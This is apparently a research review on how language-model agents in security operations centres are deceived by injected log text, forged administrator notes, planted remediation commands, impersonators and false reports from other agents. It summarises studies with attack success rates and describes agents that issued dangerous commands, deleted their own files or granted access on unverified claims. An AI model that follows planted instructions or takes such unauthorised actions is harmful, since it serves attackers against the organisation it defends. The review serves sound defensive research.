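# Robustness of Language Model Agents to Deceptive Claims in Cyber Defence

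## What do agents do in cyber defence, and what must they take on trust?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. It works from telemetry, which is the logs, metrics, traces and alerts that computers and networks produce about themselves. For most of the history of SOCs, people read this telemetry, using software to sort it. Language models now do some of the reading, and some also choose the response, such as disconnecting a laptop from the network. But much of what a SOC learns about an intruder from telemetry is text the intruder typed, so a defending model has to draw conclusions from the words of someone who wants it to be wrong.

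*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides the work of a security operations centre (SOC) into detection, analysis and response, and its analysts into tiers. Junior analysts do triage, deciding which alerts are real and urgent. More experienced analysts investigate the alerts that juniors escalate, and the most senior hunt for intrusions that no alert has flagged. The usual argument for automation is the volume of alerts, though estimates vary widely. *AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) cites surveys that put the load of a large company's SOC above 100,000 alerts a day. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 security staff by the vendor Prophet Security, gives a daily median of roughly 100 and a mean close to 1,000. The larger estimate probably counts raw detections, while the survey's figures count the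 alerts that remain after software has merged them.

In this report, an agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. The model receives an alert and a list of tools, such as a log search or a staff directory, and writes a request to use one of them. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then uses the result to choose its next request, and the loop continues until it has enough information to write a verdict. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a 14-month field study in a university's security operations centre (SOC), describes an agent of this type that investigates alerts without a person guiding each step. Because every result influences the requests that follow, a false record near the start can redirect the rest of the investigation.

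### One alert, from telemetry to repair

Roy and Singh illustrate the stages with a case in which an attacker phishes a finance analyst's password and uses it to log in to a company workstation. Over the next few minutes, monitoring tools raise separate alerts for suspicious use of PowerShell (a Windows scripting tool), irregular requests to Kerberos (the system that issues login tickets on a Windows network), signs of credential theft, and a move towards a production database server that the analyst has never used.

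These alerts start as telemetry. Software on the workstation records processes and commands, and the login servers record ticket requests. The SIEM (security information and event management) system collects and correlates these records and raises alerts, mostly using fixed rules, thresholds and signatures. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey for the security training body SANS, reports that 86% of respondents named alerts from endpoints (laptops, servers and the like) as prompts for SOC work, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users. An agent that starts from alerts sees only what those rules and people pass on.

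At triage, Roy and Singh's AgentSOC reads a short record of a successful Kerberos ticket request by the account user123 on a finance workstation, with a finance database server as the destination. It looks up the context in an internal store and finds that the account has a middling privilege level and no history of access to the server, which is rated 9 out of 10 for criticality. At this stage the system may merge alerts, enrich them, or filter out those it rates as repetitive or doubtful. The filtering matters because nobody investigates the alerts it removes.

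The investigation stage uses a language model, GPT-4, which was already old when the paper appeared. It proposes three explanations with a confidence for each: stolen credentials and movement between machines (0.74), abuse of Kerberos tickets to gain privileges (0.52), and a harmless misconfiguration (0.21). A separate program without a language model then checks each explanation against a map of the network and its permissions. Credential theft passes because a network path exists and the account's group membership allows the connection. Ticket abuse passes on the condition that higher-level credentials are present on the target. The harmless explanation fails because the map shows no service or task associated with user123.

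Containment means limiting the intrusion, for instance by isolating a computer or disabling an account. AgentSOC ranks the options with a formula:

score = 0.7 × containment value − 0.3 × business impact

Isolating the workstation has a containment value of 0.92 and an impact of 0.15, which gives a score of 0.599. Disabling the account scores 0.498 and watching scores 0.105, so the system recommends isolation. The run takes about half a second, nearly all of it spent on the language model.

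The next step would be remediation, which means repairing the cause or the damage by changing the password, removing whatever the intruder installed, and perhaps rebuilding the workstation. AgentSOC barely reaches this stage. Its actions include revoking sessions, restricting privileges, quarantining access and requiring a second login factor. A monitoring component is then meant to read new telemetry, check whether the containment worked, and record the outcome in the internal store for use in later incidents.

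The prototype provides only weak evidence of performance. Roy and Singh used a sample of 5,000 login events from Los Alamos National Laboratory and an invented network of 50 nodes, and they ran every response as a dry run, so the system never isolated a real machine. The language model also performs only one step in a fixed pipeline, which makes the prototype less of an agent than the loop described above. It is still a useful example because readers can see every input and ask what would happen if one were false.

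False records could change the outcome at several stages. The harmless explanation was rejected because no record supported it, so a false entry tying a scheduled task to user123 might have made it acceptable. The finding of "no prior access" also depends on the logs. Under the scoring formula, raising the recorded business impact of isolating the workstation from 0.15 to just under 0.5 would make disabling the account rank first. No impact figure between 0 and 1 would rank monitoring first, so an attacker who wanted the SOC only to monitor would have to corrupt an earlier stage. Because the store absorbs the results of past incidents, a falsehood that enters it once could serve as background knowledge in later incidents. Roy and Singh assume an adversary who steals credentials, moves between machines and gains privileges, but their stated assumptions do not include one who tampers with the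 records.

### Advising, asking, and acting alone

How much harm a false record can do depends on what the agent may do on its own. Some agents only advise. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a triage agent, built on a Mistral model, that has read-only access and answers "escalate" or "close". It made no mistakes on six synthetic alerts, while a set of fixed rules had a recall of 0.75, but six alerts are too few to show much about accuracy. The agent closed one alert about a suspicious browser identifier, which is text that the sender chooses, because the alert came from a system that builds software and showed no malicious signs. If no person reopens closed alerts, the agent's advice is in effect a decision.

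Other agents act only after a person approves the action, which is called having a human in the loop. AgentSOC's design requires this approval for plans with a high projected business impact and lets lower-risk plans go ahead automatically. An agent that acts alone may still have a human on the loop, someone who monitors it and can stop or reverse what it does. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) allows reversible containment only after a second "critic" agent has validated it. *PocketAgents* (2026) doesn't let the models authorise changes. Its agents file structured reports, and fixed code decides which reports may lead to a change. In AgentSOC and *SENTINEL-RL*, whether an agent must ask first depends on how much damage the action could do or how easily it can be undone.

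The clearest count of these arrangements unfortunately comes from a vendor. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) found that 14% of security professionals said AI in their SOC can act independently, including some remediation, 70% said it acts with human approval, and 13% said it only recommends. Answers differed by role. Independent action was reported by 18% of chief information security officers but 9% of threat analysts, while 5% of the officers and 27% of the analysts said their AI was advisory only. The analysts' answers are probably more accurate because they work more closely with the tools.

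Surveys from bodies that do not sell SOC software suggest less autonomy, or at least less organised use. Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined SOC workflow; the other 43% use them outside one. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, reports that 47% of practitioners use AI for incident investigation and 39% for automated incident response, while 7% of AI users call their deployment fully autonomous, meaning it runs with very little oversight. Even these figures need some discounting, because all 536 SANS respondents worked for organisations that were adopting AI or planning to, and SANS lists fourteen companies as sponsors, including Microsoft and Google.

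"AI" in these surveys also covers much more than agents. In Darktrace's sample, 67% said they use agentic AI in their security tools, but Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents for any purpose. These figures are hard to reconcile, and Darktrace itself suspects that some respondents misidentify the type of AI they have. Dropzone AI, a vendor with no obvious motive to understate the market, cites a Gartner estimate of 1% to 5% market penetration for stand-alone SOC agents, against 20% to 50% for AI assistants inside existing security products. Use is growing fast, and The Hacker News (2026) cites a survey in which the use of AI agents in SOCs rose 118% in a year.

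Academic fieldwork gives a similar impression. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners in an open-ended format because it was unclear whether and how SOCs were using language models. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that practitioners consistently regard AI as an aid to analysts, not as an independent actor. This evidence suggests that in 2026 models usually investigate or recommend while a person decides. A minority of SOCs have agents that contain intrusions on their own, but nobody has measured well how large that minority is.

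### Records that the suspect helps to write

An outsider can put text into security logs without breaking in, whereas they would have to break in to change the internal documents read by an agent that answers questions about company policy. A web server records the address that each visitor requested and the browser identifier that the visitor's software sent, and a login service may record the username that someone tried. The visitor chooses all three, and these systems record them on purpose because unusual values are often evidence of an attack. For example, an analyst recognises an attempt to smuggle database commands into a website by seeing those commands in the requested address. If a SOC deleted everything an attacker could have written, it would lose much of the evidence it needs.

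A single log line can contain data from several sources. The server supplies the time and the response code, while the visitor supplies the address and the browser identifier. The provenance of a piece of data is where it came from and who could have written or changed it. A matching rule in a SIEM works well enough on data of mixed provenance because it only compares the visitor's text, as a string of characters, with a pattern. But a language model processes the record as language, together with its own instructions, and nothing in the combined text reliably shows who wrote each part.

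Fields differ in how much of their content an attacker can control. A username in a successful login must belong to a real account, so the phisher in the finance case could choose little beyond which account to steal. A service that records a failed login stores whatever someone typed as the username, even if no such account exists. The attacker has even more freedom in the PowerShell alert, because they compose the command and a full record of it preserves their wording.

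### Deception and plain error

A deceptive claim is false content that someone places where an agent will read it, to change the agent's judgement or action. It can work in several ways, and the finance case can illustrate each.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions to a model in data that the model reads while doing its task, and the attack succeeds if the model follows them. For example, the phisher might add a comment to the PowerShell command telling any model that reads it to treat the alert as closed.

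Asserted authority is a claim to speak for someone entitled to decide, made without proof of identity or permission. For example, someone might add a note to the incident ticket, signed with the name of the head of IT, saying that the analyst's access to the database is approved. The claim succeeds if the agent defers to the supposed author, even if the note contains no orders.

Falsified telemetry consists of records that mislead because an attacker wrote part of their content, forged them or suppressed others. For example, an attacker could invent a few weeks of logins to the database server, which would remove the "no prior access" flag. The agent would then be misled even if it reasoned correctly, because the facts it was given are false. A filter that searches for suspicious instructions would find none, which is why the telemetry manipulation study by Pasquini and colleagues is of interest.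 Real attacks can combine methods, for example by planting an order in a log entry and falsely attributing it to the SOC manager.

An agent can also go wrong without being deceived, by hallucinating. *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes hallucination as the production of fluent but factually incorrect statements. For example, an agent may invent a link between two genuine log entries and base later conclusions on it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) cites studies of general reasoning tasks in which an early error spread among cooperating agents through their shared notes. In Bromiley's survey, about two-thirds of practitioners reported that an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the previous twelve months. Respondents were not asked whether an attacker had caused this.

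This distinction affects how to interpret test results. If an agent misreads one honest alert in fifty, some of those errors will fall on serious incidents but most on trivial ones, and the SOC can estimate the damage from the average. An attacker who can influence the record chooses which alert the agent misreads and in which direction, so the average no longer predicts much. An agent can therefore score well on honest telemetry and still fail completely on the one alert an attacker has prepared.

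### Three attackers

What an attacker can falsify depends on what access he has. The weakest attacker is an outsider who can only send requests and emails to the company. He chooses the web addresses, browser identifiers and attempted usernames in his requests, and he writes the text of his emails. He also controls how many he sends and when, so he can hide one request among thousands or trigger alerts when he chooses. He can make an employee's account look like the target or even the source of trouble by repeatedly failing to log in under that employee's name. He cannot delete records or write the fields that the server fills in.

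An intruder with administrator rights on a host can do much more. He can edit, forge or erase records stored on it, and he can stop the monitoring software or leave it running and feed it false events to send onwards. At first, he controls only that machine. In the finance case, an intruder with full control of the workstation could rewrite its PowerShell history, but the login server keeps its own record of the Kerberos request, and the SIEM may already hold copies of the entries he wants to change. To falsify either, he would also have to take over the system that holds it.

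The impersonator needs no access to telemetry. He can write in tickets or chat, through a stolen account or through a help desk that believes his story. He falsifies the explanation of the records, claiming that the odd login is scheduled maintenance, that a manager has approved the access, or that a colleague has already looked into the alert. Such claims can arrive as user reports, which the SOCs of 77% of Crowley's respondents respond to, with good reason, since users do notice real attacks. Checking which account sent the message won't expose an impersonator who uses a stolen account, because the account itself is genuine. The phisher in the finance case has the analyst's password from the start. If the same password opens the ticket system, he can report the strange login himself, in the analyst's name, and explain it away.

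## Why does a claim of authority sway an agent?

In the finance case, a comment in the incident ticket appears to show the head of IT approving the analyst's access. Before relying on it, an agent needs to check three things separately, because confirming one does not confirm the others: whether the head of IT wrote the comment, whether anything supports it, such as an earlier access request, and whether the head of IT has the authority to approve this access, since the decision might belong to whoever owns the financial data.

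*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) builds its framework on the separation of authentication, verification and authorisation. Authentication establishes who sent a message, verification requires evidence for its content, and authorisation requires a permission that covers the particular action. In Boots's example, an organisation's agent prepares an event brief with help from an outside agent. The helper says the brief has been checked and asks for immediate publication, on the grounds that the two agents had already agreed to work together. Even if the helper is who it claims to be and the brief is accurate, the organisation authorised only a draft. Norman Hardy described the underlying problem in 1988 as the "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate powers on the outsider's behalf. A SOC agent that can disable accounts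 also holds powers that an outsider could trick it into using.

A SOC can separately check who wrote a comment, whether its content is true, and whether the writer has the authority to approve the action. The login system, or a call to a known number, can show who wrote it. Telemetry from a machine the writer doesn't control can support or undermine what it says. A list of who may approve what can show whether the writer has permission. A claim of authority sways an agent when the agent skips these checks and relies on the comment's wording.

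### What a log field can prove

An outsider can put the same kind of comment into a log through a field he controls. For example, he could write in his browser identifier, in the style of a SOC administrator, that this traffic is on an approved list.

The stored record is good evidence that a request containing the note arrived at a certain time, but not of who wrote it, because anyone on the internet can type a job title. It isn't evidence that the note is true either. If an approved list exists, it is in the SOC's own configuration, where the agent could look it up. The record also can't grant permission, because even a real administrator doesn't change the SOC's rules by sending a web request. The note gives the agent no reason to close the alert, and it is a reason for suspicion, because administrators don't normally leave instructions in browser identifiers.

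An experienced analyst sees this at once because she knows who fills in which field. A language model also receives the field's name, so it is not obvious why the note would fool it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation based on how models represent the source of a text. Developers use one tag to mark the user's request and another to mark the output of a tool, such as a log search. They train the model to follow the user and to treat tool output only as information. Ye and colleagues examined whether the model's internal representations preserve this distinction.

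The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to infer the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same each time, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then put real user messages inside tool-output tags. If the model tracked tags, the probe should have identified these messages as tool output. Instead, in four open models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B), the probe gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the messages came from the user and at most 20% that they came from a tool. The style of the text influenced the result more than the tag did.

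Simply stating that text comes from the user can have a similar effect. Ye and colleagues placed the same harmful instruction in 212 framings and ranked them by how strongly the instruction registered as the user's. Framings that stated the text came from the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5%. Across 1,000 attempts on an agent summarising web pages, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the instruction registered least strongly as the user's and 70% of the time where it registered most strongly.

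A log entry headed with an administrator's title is a declaration of this kind, so role confusion is a plausible reason why it works. But Ye and colleagues tested no security logs, and they probed only models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. The note could also succeed without role confusion, because the model may correctly treat it as data and still believe it. If the note were true, the entry would be harmless.

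Ye and colleagues also argue that models resist well-known attacks mostly because training has made the wording familiar, not because they track where text came from. If so, well-known attack phrases should fail and less familiar claims of authority should succeed. Two tests on operational logs found roughly this pattern.

### Forged notes in security logs

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested text injected into the log fields that an outside attacker controls. Their attacker has no credentials and can't alter a log after the SOC has stored it. They know that a language model reads the logs somewhere but don't know its instructions.

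Pandey and Bhujang had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, label log entries, summarise them or recommend remediation. They generated 200 entries for each task, 120 of them malicious. The attacks included SQL injection (smuggling database commands into a web request), login attempts with stolen passwords, and DNS tunnelling (hiding data in the lookups that turn website names into addresses). They injected text into one randomly chosen field of each malicious entry and left the benign entries unchanged.

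There were four kinds of injected text. A direct override was a command to disregard the model's instructions and call the log entry benign. A "persona hijack" was a forged note in the name of a SOC administrator or team lead, describing the entry as approved and asking for a benign label. "Context manipulation" imitated the structure of the model's input, for example with a marker that seemed to end the log, followed by a finished verdict. The fourth kind was an override disguised as encoded data.

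They tried each kind against four set-ups. The undefended set-up gave the model the log fields as plain text. Structured prompting put each field inside tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. Sanitising added a filter that replaced suspicious keywords. Constrained output used structured prompting without the filter and forced the answer into a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations. With three tasks, this made 48 conditions.

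The table shows the percentage of the 120 malicious entries on which each of the two more successful kinds of text worked. The text worked on labels if the model called the entry benign, and on remediation if the model recommended no action or discouraged escalation. It worked on summaries if the model accepted the injected verdict, left out the attack or concluded that the activity was harmless when the log contradicted this.

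| Set-up | Labels, forged note | Labels, forged structure | Summaries, forged note | Summaries, forged structure | Remediation, forged note | Remediation, forged structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 68 | 17 | 49 | 96 | 34 | 39 |
| Structured | 15 | 17 | 44 | 75 | 11 | 37 |
| Sanitised | 22 | 22 | 35 | 27 | 21 | 8 |
| Constrained | 33 | 16 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 10 |

A forged administrator's note led the agent to label 68% of the malicious entries as benign. Direct overrides, the attack most people would think of first, never produced a benign label under any set-up. On the other tasks, their highest success rate was 15%, on sanitised summaries. The fake encoded text failed in every test.

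Averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 17.3% with structured prompting, 13.2% with sanitising and 11.8% with constrained output. Constrained output was the best defence overall, but forged notes in the labelling task still succeeded 33% of the time against it, compared with 15% against structured prompting alone. The margin of error is about 7 to 9 percentage points, so this gap is probably real, but the difference between 15% and the sanitiser's 22% could be due to chance.

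Pandey and Bhujang explain the 33% by timing. The model reads the forged note before the limit on the form of its answer takes effect, and a choice between only two labels then tips doubtful cases towards benign. This can't be the full explanation, because they also describe the constrained set-up as offering a third label, "suspicious". Whatever the explanation, a SOC that restricts its agent to fixed categories makes the answers easier for software to process, but not necessarily more accurate.

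Forged structure did the most harm to summaries, where it succeeded on 96% of undefended entries. A model can mislead an analyst simply by leaving the attack out of its summary. Pandey and Bhujang recorded almost no explicit benign labels in these summaries and warn that software searching for such labels would miss nearly every successful attack. Their one worked example describes the entry as classified benign, which seems to conflict with a recorded rate of zero, so the scoring of summaries may be imprecise. Omissions are still dangerous because an analyst who reads only the summary has no reason to open the log.

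All 48 conditions put injected text in the malicious entries, so the study has no baseline for how often the model would have missed the same attacks without it. The failed injections are a partial substitute. GPT-4o-mini called none of the entries with a direct override benign, which suggests that it recognises the underlying attacks easily. But an override in a log is itself a sign of an attack and may have made the model more suspicious, so it might have missed some of the attacks without the override.

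The gap between 68% and 0% doesn't measure the effect of the administrator's title alone either, because the forged note gives a reason for the benign label and the override doesn't. Isolating the title's effect would require comparing the same note with and without its signature, and the four kinds of text don't include such a pair.

The results come from synthetic logs and one model that was already old in 2026. Real SOC software shortens and reformats fields, which might break an injection or help it. Newer models may well do better. Pandey and Bhujang calibrated a simulated analyst to earlier research. The simulation predicted that direct overrides would succeed on 92% of undefended entries, but none succeeded against the real model. This shows how quickly such findings date, so the 68% may not apply to a model released in 2026.

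### From a false label to a dangerous command

In that study, GPT-4o-mini only wrote text. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models tools for reading cloud logs and running commands. The agents were debugging software, not investigating intrusions, but a SOC agent that carries out remediation is in much the same position. An attacker doesn't need special access here either, because if he types something that makes an application fail, the error message will usually quote it.

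Shah wrote 42 items, including application logs, error reports, and records of software builds and account activity, and set them up in a real Amazon cloud account. Thirty-two contained a planted command that would, for example, give an account more privileges, copy data out or, in six cases, run the attacker's own code. The other ten were controls with realistic errors but no attack. Some of these controls listed the steps staff had already taken to resolve an incident, to test whether an agent would repeat them. The test software intercepted every command before it could run.

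Shah tested each model under three prompts on 9 and 10 April 2026. The "active" prompt allowed the model to investigate and fix problems, the "passive" prompt told it to report its findings without fixing anything, and the "encouraged" prompt told it to carry out any fix it identified. Under each prompt, each model completed five trials per item, or 160 attack trials and 50 control trials.

Shah used two measures of harm. An agent counted as hijacked if its first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. The broader measure counted any dangerous command, including one the model devised itself. The table gives both measures for the active prompt and, for comparison, the broader measure for the benign controls. The last column gives the number of attack trials, out of 160, in which the model recognised an injection.

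| Model | Planted command, verbatim | Any dangerous command, attack trials | Any dangerous command, benign controls | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 15 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 14 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 16 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 34 |
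| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 115 |

The wording of the planted text strongly affected whether models followed it. GPT-4o refused an item labelled as a system override in all five trials, but in all five trials of another item it issued the planted command, which was presented as the fix prescribed by a numbered operating procedure. Shah reports that other models also caught the obvious items but failed on those that cited invented procedures. Devstral 2 cited the log as its justification, explaining that "the resolution is documented in the logs" before it issued a command to widen an account's privileges.

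Here the attacker invokes the authority of the company's own rules rather than that of a person, and the agent treats a reference to a procedure as if it were the procedure itself. A human engineer could look up the procedure number. Shah's agents had tools for reading the test logs and running commands but no register of procedures, so the safe course was to stop and ask. The disguise works partly because genuine error messages often recommend a fix, and a debugging agent that ignored all such advice would be less useful.

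Recognising the attack wasn't enough to prevent harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised an injection in 72% of attack trials and never issued a planted command, but it issued dangerous commands of its own in 19.4%. In one of Shah's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified an item as suspicious and removed the most visible sign of the attack, the part that would have sent data to an outside address. It still issued the rest, a command to change a production setting, which was part of what the attacker wanted.

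Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of attack trials and in 18% of benign controls, where there was no attack, so the 15.6% is no evidence that the attacks had any effect. The better evidence is that it issued the planted command word for word in 8.8% of attack trials, since the controls contained no planted command to copy. Sonnet issued dangerous commands in 31 of 160 attack trials and in none of the 50 controls, so the attacks probably did influence it. This comparison is still imperfect, because the controls described different incidents and some of the attack items may have called for more repair work.

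Llama 3.3 70B issued a dangerous command in 22 of 50 benign control trials. Such an agent would be unsafe in a SOC even with no attacker present, and it would be hard to tell from its behaviour when an attacker had arrived.

Permission to act had a strong effect. Under the passive prompt, Llama issued the planted command in 30% of trials, but no other model exceeded 1.9%, and no model issued a dangerous command on the controls. On the six items whose planted command would have run the attacker's code, the encouraged prompt raised GPT-4o's count from 22 to 28 out of 30 trials but lowered Llama's from 29 to 19. Neither Claude model tried to run the attacker's code under any prompt.

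Shah also tested four guardrails, which are filters outside the agent's model. They scanned the text without blocking anything so that Shah could count what they caught. Amazon's guardrail doesn't inspect the results that tools return, so it couldn't detect these attacks. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 attack items, the one with the obvious system override. Google's Model Armor flagged none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI flagged one attack item and one benign control. The filters did detect the same injected text when Shah submitted it without the surrounding log. Shah concludes that timestamps, service names and error codes hide the injected text from the filters, because their developers trained them on more obvious attacks.

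Scanning the agent's outgoing commands worked somewhat better. A command that widens an account's privileges looks much the same whatever argument led the agent to issue it, so a filter on commands doesn't have to classify the argument as honest or deceptive.

### Claims from users and colleagues

An agent has no good reason to believe what text in a log field claims about its author. Chat messages and tickets are harder to judge, because a real manager may well use them to give instructions. Impersonators rely on the agent being unable to dismiss everything sent through these channels.

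People already exploit this weakness to get help from models. Cisco Talos, a threat-intelligence team, reported in August 2026 that an unverified claim of ownership or permission was often enough to make models comply. The people in that report were using models to build attacks, not deceiving a defender's agent. No published study appears to have placed an impersonator in a SOC's chat or ticket queue and measured how the agent responded, so the closest evidence comes from agents with other jobs.

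In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues let twenty researchers interact with a group of agents for two weeks and encouraged the researchers to try to break the agents. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, and control of their own virtual machines. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) uses several of these cases to show how identity checks fail. In one case, a researcher changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and opened a private channel. The agent inferred from the name and tone that he was the owner, deleted its memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access.

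In another case, two agents were rightly suspicious of an email from someone who claimed to be their owner. They tried to verify it by asking the owner's Discord account, which the attacker might have taken over. In a third case, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both answers came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the owner. These agents did seem to check, but with the wrong source. In the finance case, an agent that messaged the analyst's account to ask about the strange login might get a reassuring answer from the phisher. The agent would have to use a channel that the phisher couldn't access with a stolen password, such as a phone number already on file.

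Unlike case studies, *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents fail, though it tests personal agents that manage someone's money and data. The attackers, played by GPT-5.4, could only send messages. They posed as relatives, officials or business contacts and worked up from small requests to large ones. An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorised payment or gave away credentials.

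On the Chinese-language tasks, the success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On the English tasks, which did not include GPT-6, it ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. He and colleagues also found that every model used the available tools to check the attacker's claims, for example by calling the relative in question, in fewer than 32% of the places where a check was possible.

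Agents that checked more often didn't resist deception better. On the Chinese tasks, DeepSeek-v4 checked 31.6% of the time and lost in 75% of cases, while GPT-6 checked only 13.8% of the time and lost least often. GPT-6 seems to have protected itself mainly by declining rather than by finding out who was speaking. That kind of resistance is of limited use to a SOC, because an agent that doesn't believe a manager's real approval of maintenance may isolate a healthy server. In the hardest tasks, the attacker's accomplices controlled the channels used for checking and confirmed the false story, so more checking could give an agent more false reassurance.

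He and colleagues then had the attackers add blunt orders to their messages, such as an instruction to ignore the safety rules. On the Chinese tasks, this raised the attackers' success rate against GPT-6 from 16.9% to 42.5% but lowered it against Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.0% to 15.6%. Perhaps the blunt order alerted Opus to a deception it would otherwise have missed. Whatever the reason, how well a model resists blunt orders is a poor guide to how it will respond to a polite stranger with a plausible story.

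### Reports from other agents

Some SOC designs divide the work between several agents, so much of what each agent reads comes from the others. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied this arrangement in a simulated network with five defending agents. Each agent saw only its own part of the network and sent the others a single byte at every step. Five bits showed which parts of the network it had seen malicious activity from, two gave the level of compromise in its own part, and one showed whether it was busy.

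In a 500-step run, one of the five agents used OpenAI's o3-mini, while the other four were conventional programs trained by trial and error. When the others reported a possible compromise, the o3-mini agent sometimes removed processes from its own machines as a precaution or blocked traffic from another zone. Each message was a single byte, too small to include evidence, and the agent couldn't see the other parts of the network, so it had to act on the warning alone or disregard it. It also sometimes misidentified the sender, attributing agent 3's message to agent 4.

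None of the other agents was lying, so Castro and colleagues' results can't show how well o3-mini would cope with deception. A defender should act on an honest agent's warning. But with this design, an intruder who took control of one agent might get another, uncompromised agent to cut off part of the network by sending it a single false byte. The intruder wouldn't have to forge an identity, because the message would come from a genuine member of the team.

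Boots tested deliberate deception between agents, using the small open model Qwen3-4B in the event-brief scenario and a similar task. One test isolates the effect of a claimed title, which *Poisoning the Watchtower* does not do. A dishonest agent asked another to mark a figure as verified although it had no supporting record. In one version, the dishonest agent also said that it was the verification coordinator and that it certified the figure. The recipient did not verify the figure in any of the 60 trials with the title or the 60 without it. In a parallel test of permission, the dishonest agent pressed for a release that the user had not approved, and the recipient requested the release in all 60 trials of each version.

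The title therefore made no visible difference, but the test could hardly have detected one where permission was at issue, because the recipient already failed every time without the title. Boots doesn't treat the result as proof that the model resists authority. The result does raise the possibility that forged notes in logs succeed more because of the excuse they contain than because of the signature.

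Appealing to an earlier agreement made the recipient more likely to request an unauthorised release. The recipient had agreed to prepare a brief and have it reviewed, and the dishonest agent later asked for the brief to be released to the public. The recipient requested the release in 26 of 60 trials (43.3%) when the dishonest agent did not mention the agreement, and in 58 of 60 (96.7%) when the dishonest agent cited it as a reason to proceed. The recipient's facts were correct and its permissions unchanged throughout.

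This result is harder to interpret because, in a control condition with no earlier agreement, the recipient requested the release in all 60 trials. The agreement's promise of a separate review may have restrained the model, and the later appeal may have removed that restraint. Boots cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this control because the preceding conversation also differed. In a SOC, the equivalent trick would be to ask an agent to help close duplicate alerts, and later cite that help as a reason to close an important alert.

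In a separate comparison, when Boots showed recipients where each report came from and what it was based on, the share of trials with an unauthorised request rose from 47.5% to 76.25%. Nobody knows why, but information about a report's origin doesn't specify what an agent is allowed to do. When Boots added checks on the evidence and on the scope of the permission, the rate fell to 15%, and the agents still completed all 80 honest tasks. Software outside the model blocked the remaining unauthorised requests.

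False reports can also gain credibility by repetition. If three agents repeat one agent's mistaken verdict, a fourth may count them as three independent confirmations. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) compared reports from several publishers with reports from a single publisher, all based on the same unsupported claim. Qwen3-4B wrongly treated the claim as verified in 78.3% of cases with several publishers and 75.0% with one, a difference too small to support the idea that apparent agreement adds influence. The main problem was how often the model accepted the claim from a single publisher.

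Correcting the source didn't automatically correct the reports that relied on it. When a correction named the dependent reports, agents repaired 36 of 63, compared with 16 of 63 when it didn't. Invalid decisions fell from 14.4% to 8.1%. In a SOC, reopening a wrongly closed alert may therefore leave the false explanation in summaries and case notes, where the next agent will find it under a trusted colleague's name.

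## How does false telemetry mislead an agent that ignores planted commands?

An agent can refuse every instruction it finds in a log and still be misled, because it also relies on the log for facts. An attacker can write part of a genuine record, forge a whole record, or suppress one. Each method requires a different kind of access and leads to a different kind of mistake.

### Written, forged and missing records

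The easiest method is to supply some of the content of a genuine record, such as a browser identifier or an attempted username, which requires only a public website or login page. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a design for agents that investigate intruders who touch decoy cloud resources, points out that cloud logs can also be manipulated this way because clients choose the names of stored objects. Decoys that accept uploads add to the problem, because an intruder can write anything in them and can expect a defender to read it.

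An outsider can use such content to give other records a harmless explanation. In the finance case, an outsider could make a series of failed logins, each time entering a claim that the login service is faulty as the username. An agent that believed the claim might attribute the real alerts about stolen credentials to the same fault.

A forged record describes an event that never happened. The attacker usually needs an account or a machine inside the organisation to create one, but doesn't need to persuade the agent of anything. An agent that saw fake records of earlier logins by a finance analyst would conclude on its own that the latest login was routine.

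*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often each has worked before. An attacker submits false reports that a secure library failed and that a malicious one succeeded, so the agent begins to recommend the malicious one. Forgery may be easier where customers' own software sends the telemetry, because a single dishonest customer could supply most of the false reports.

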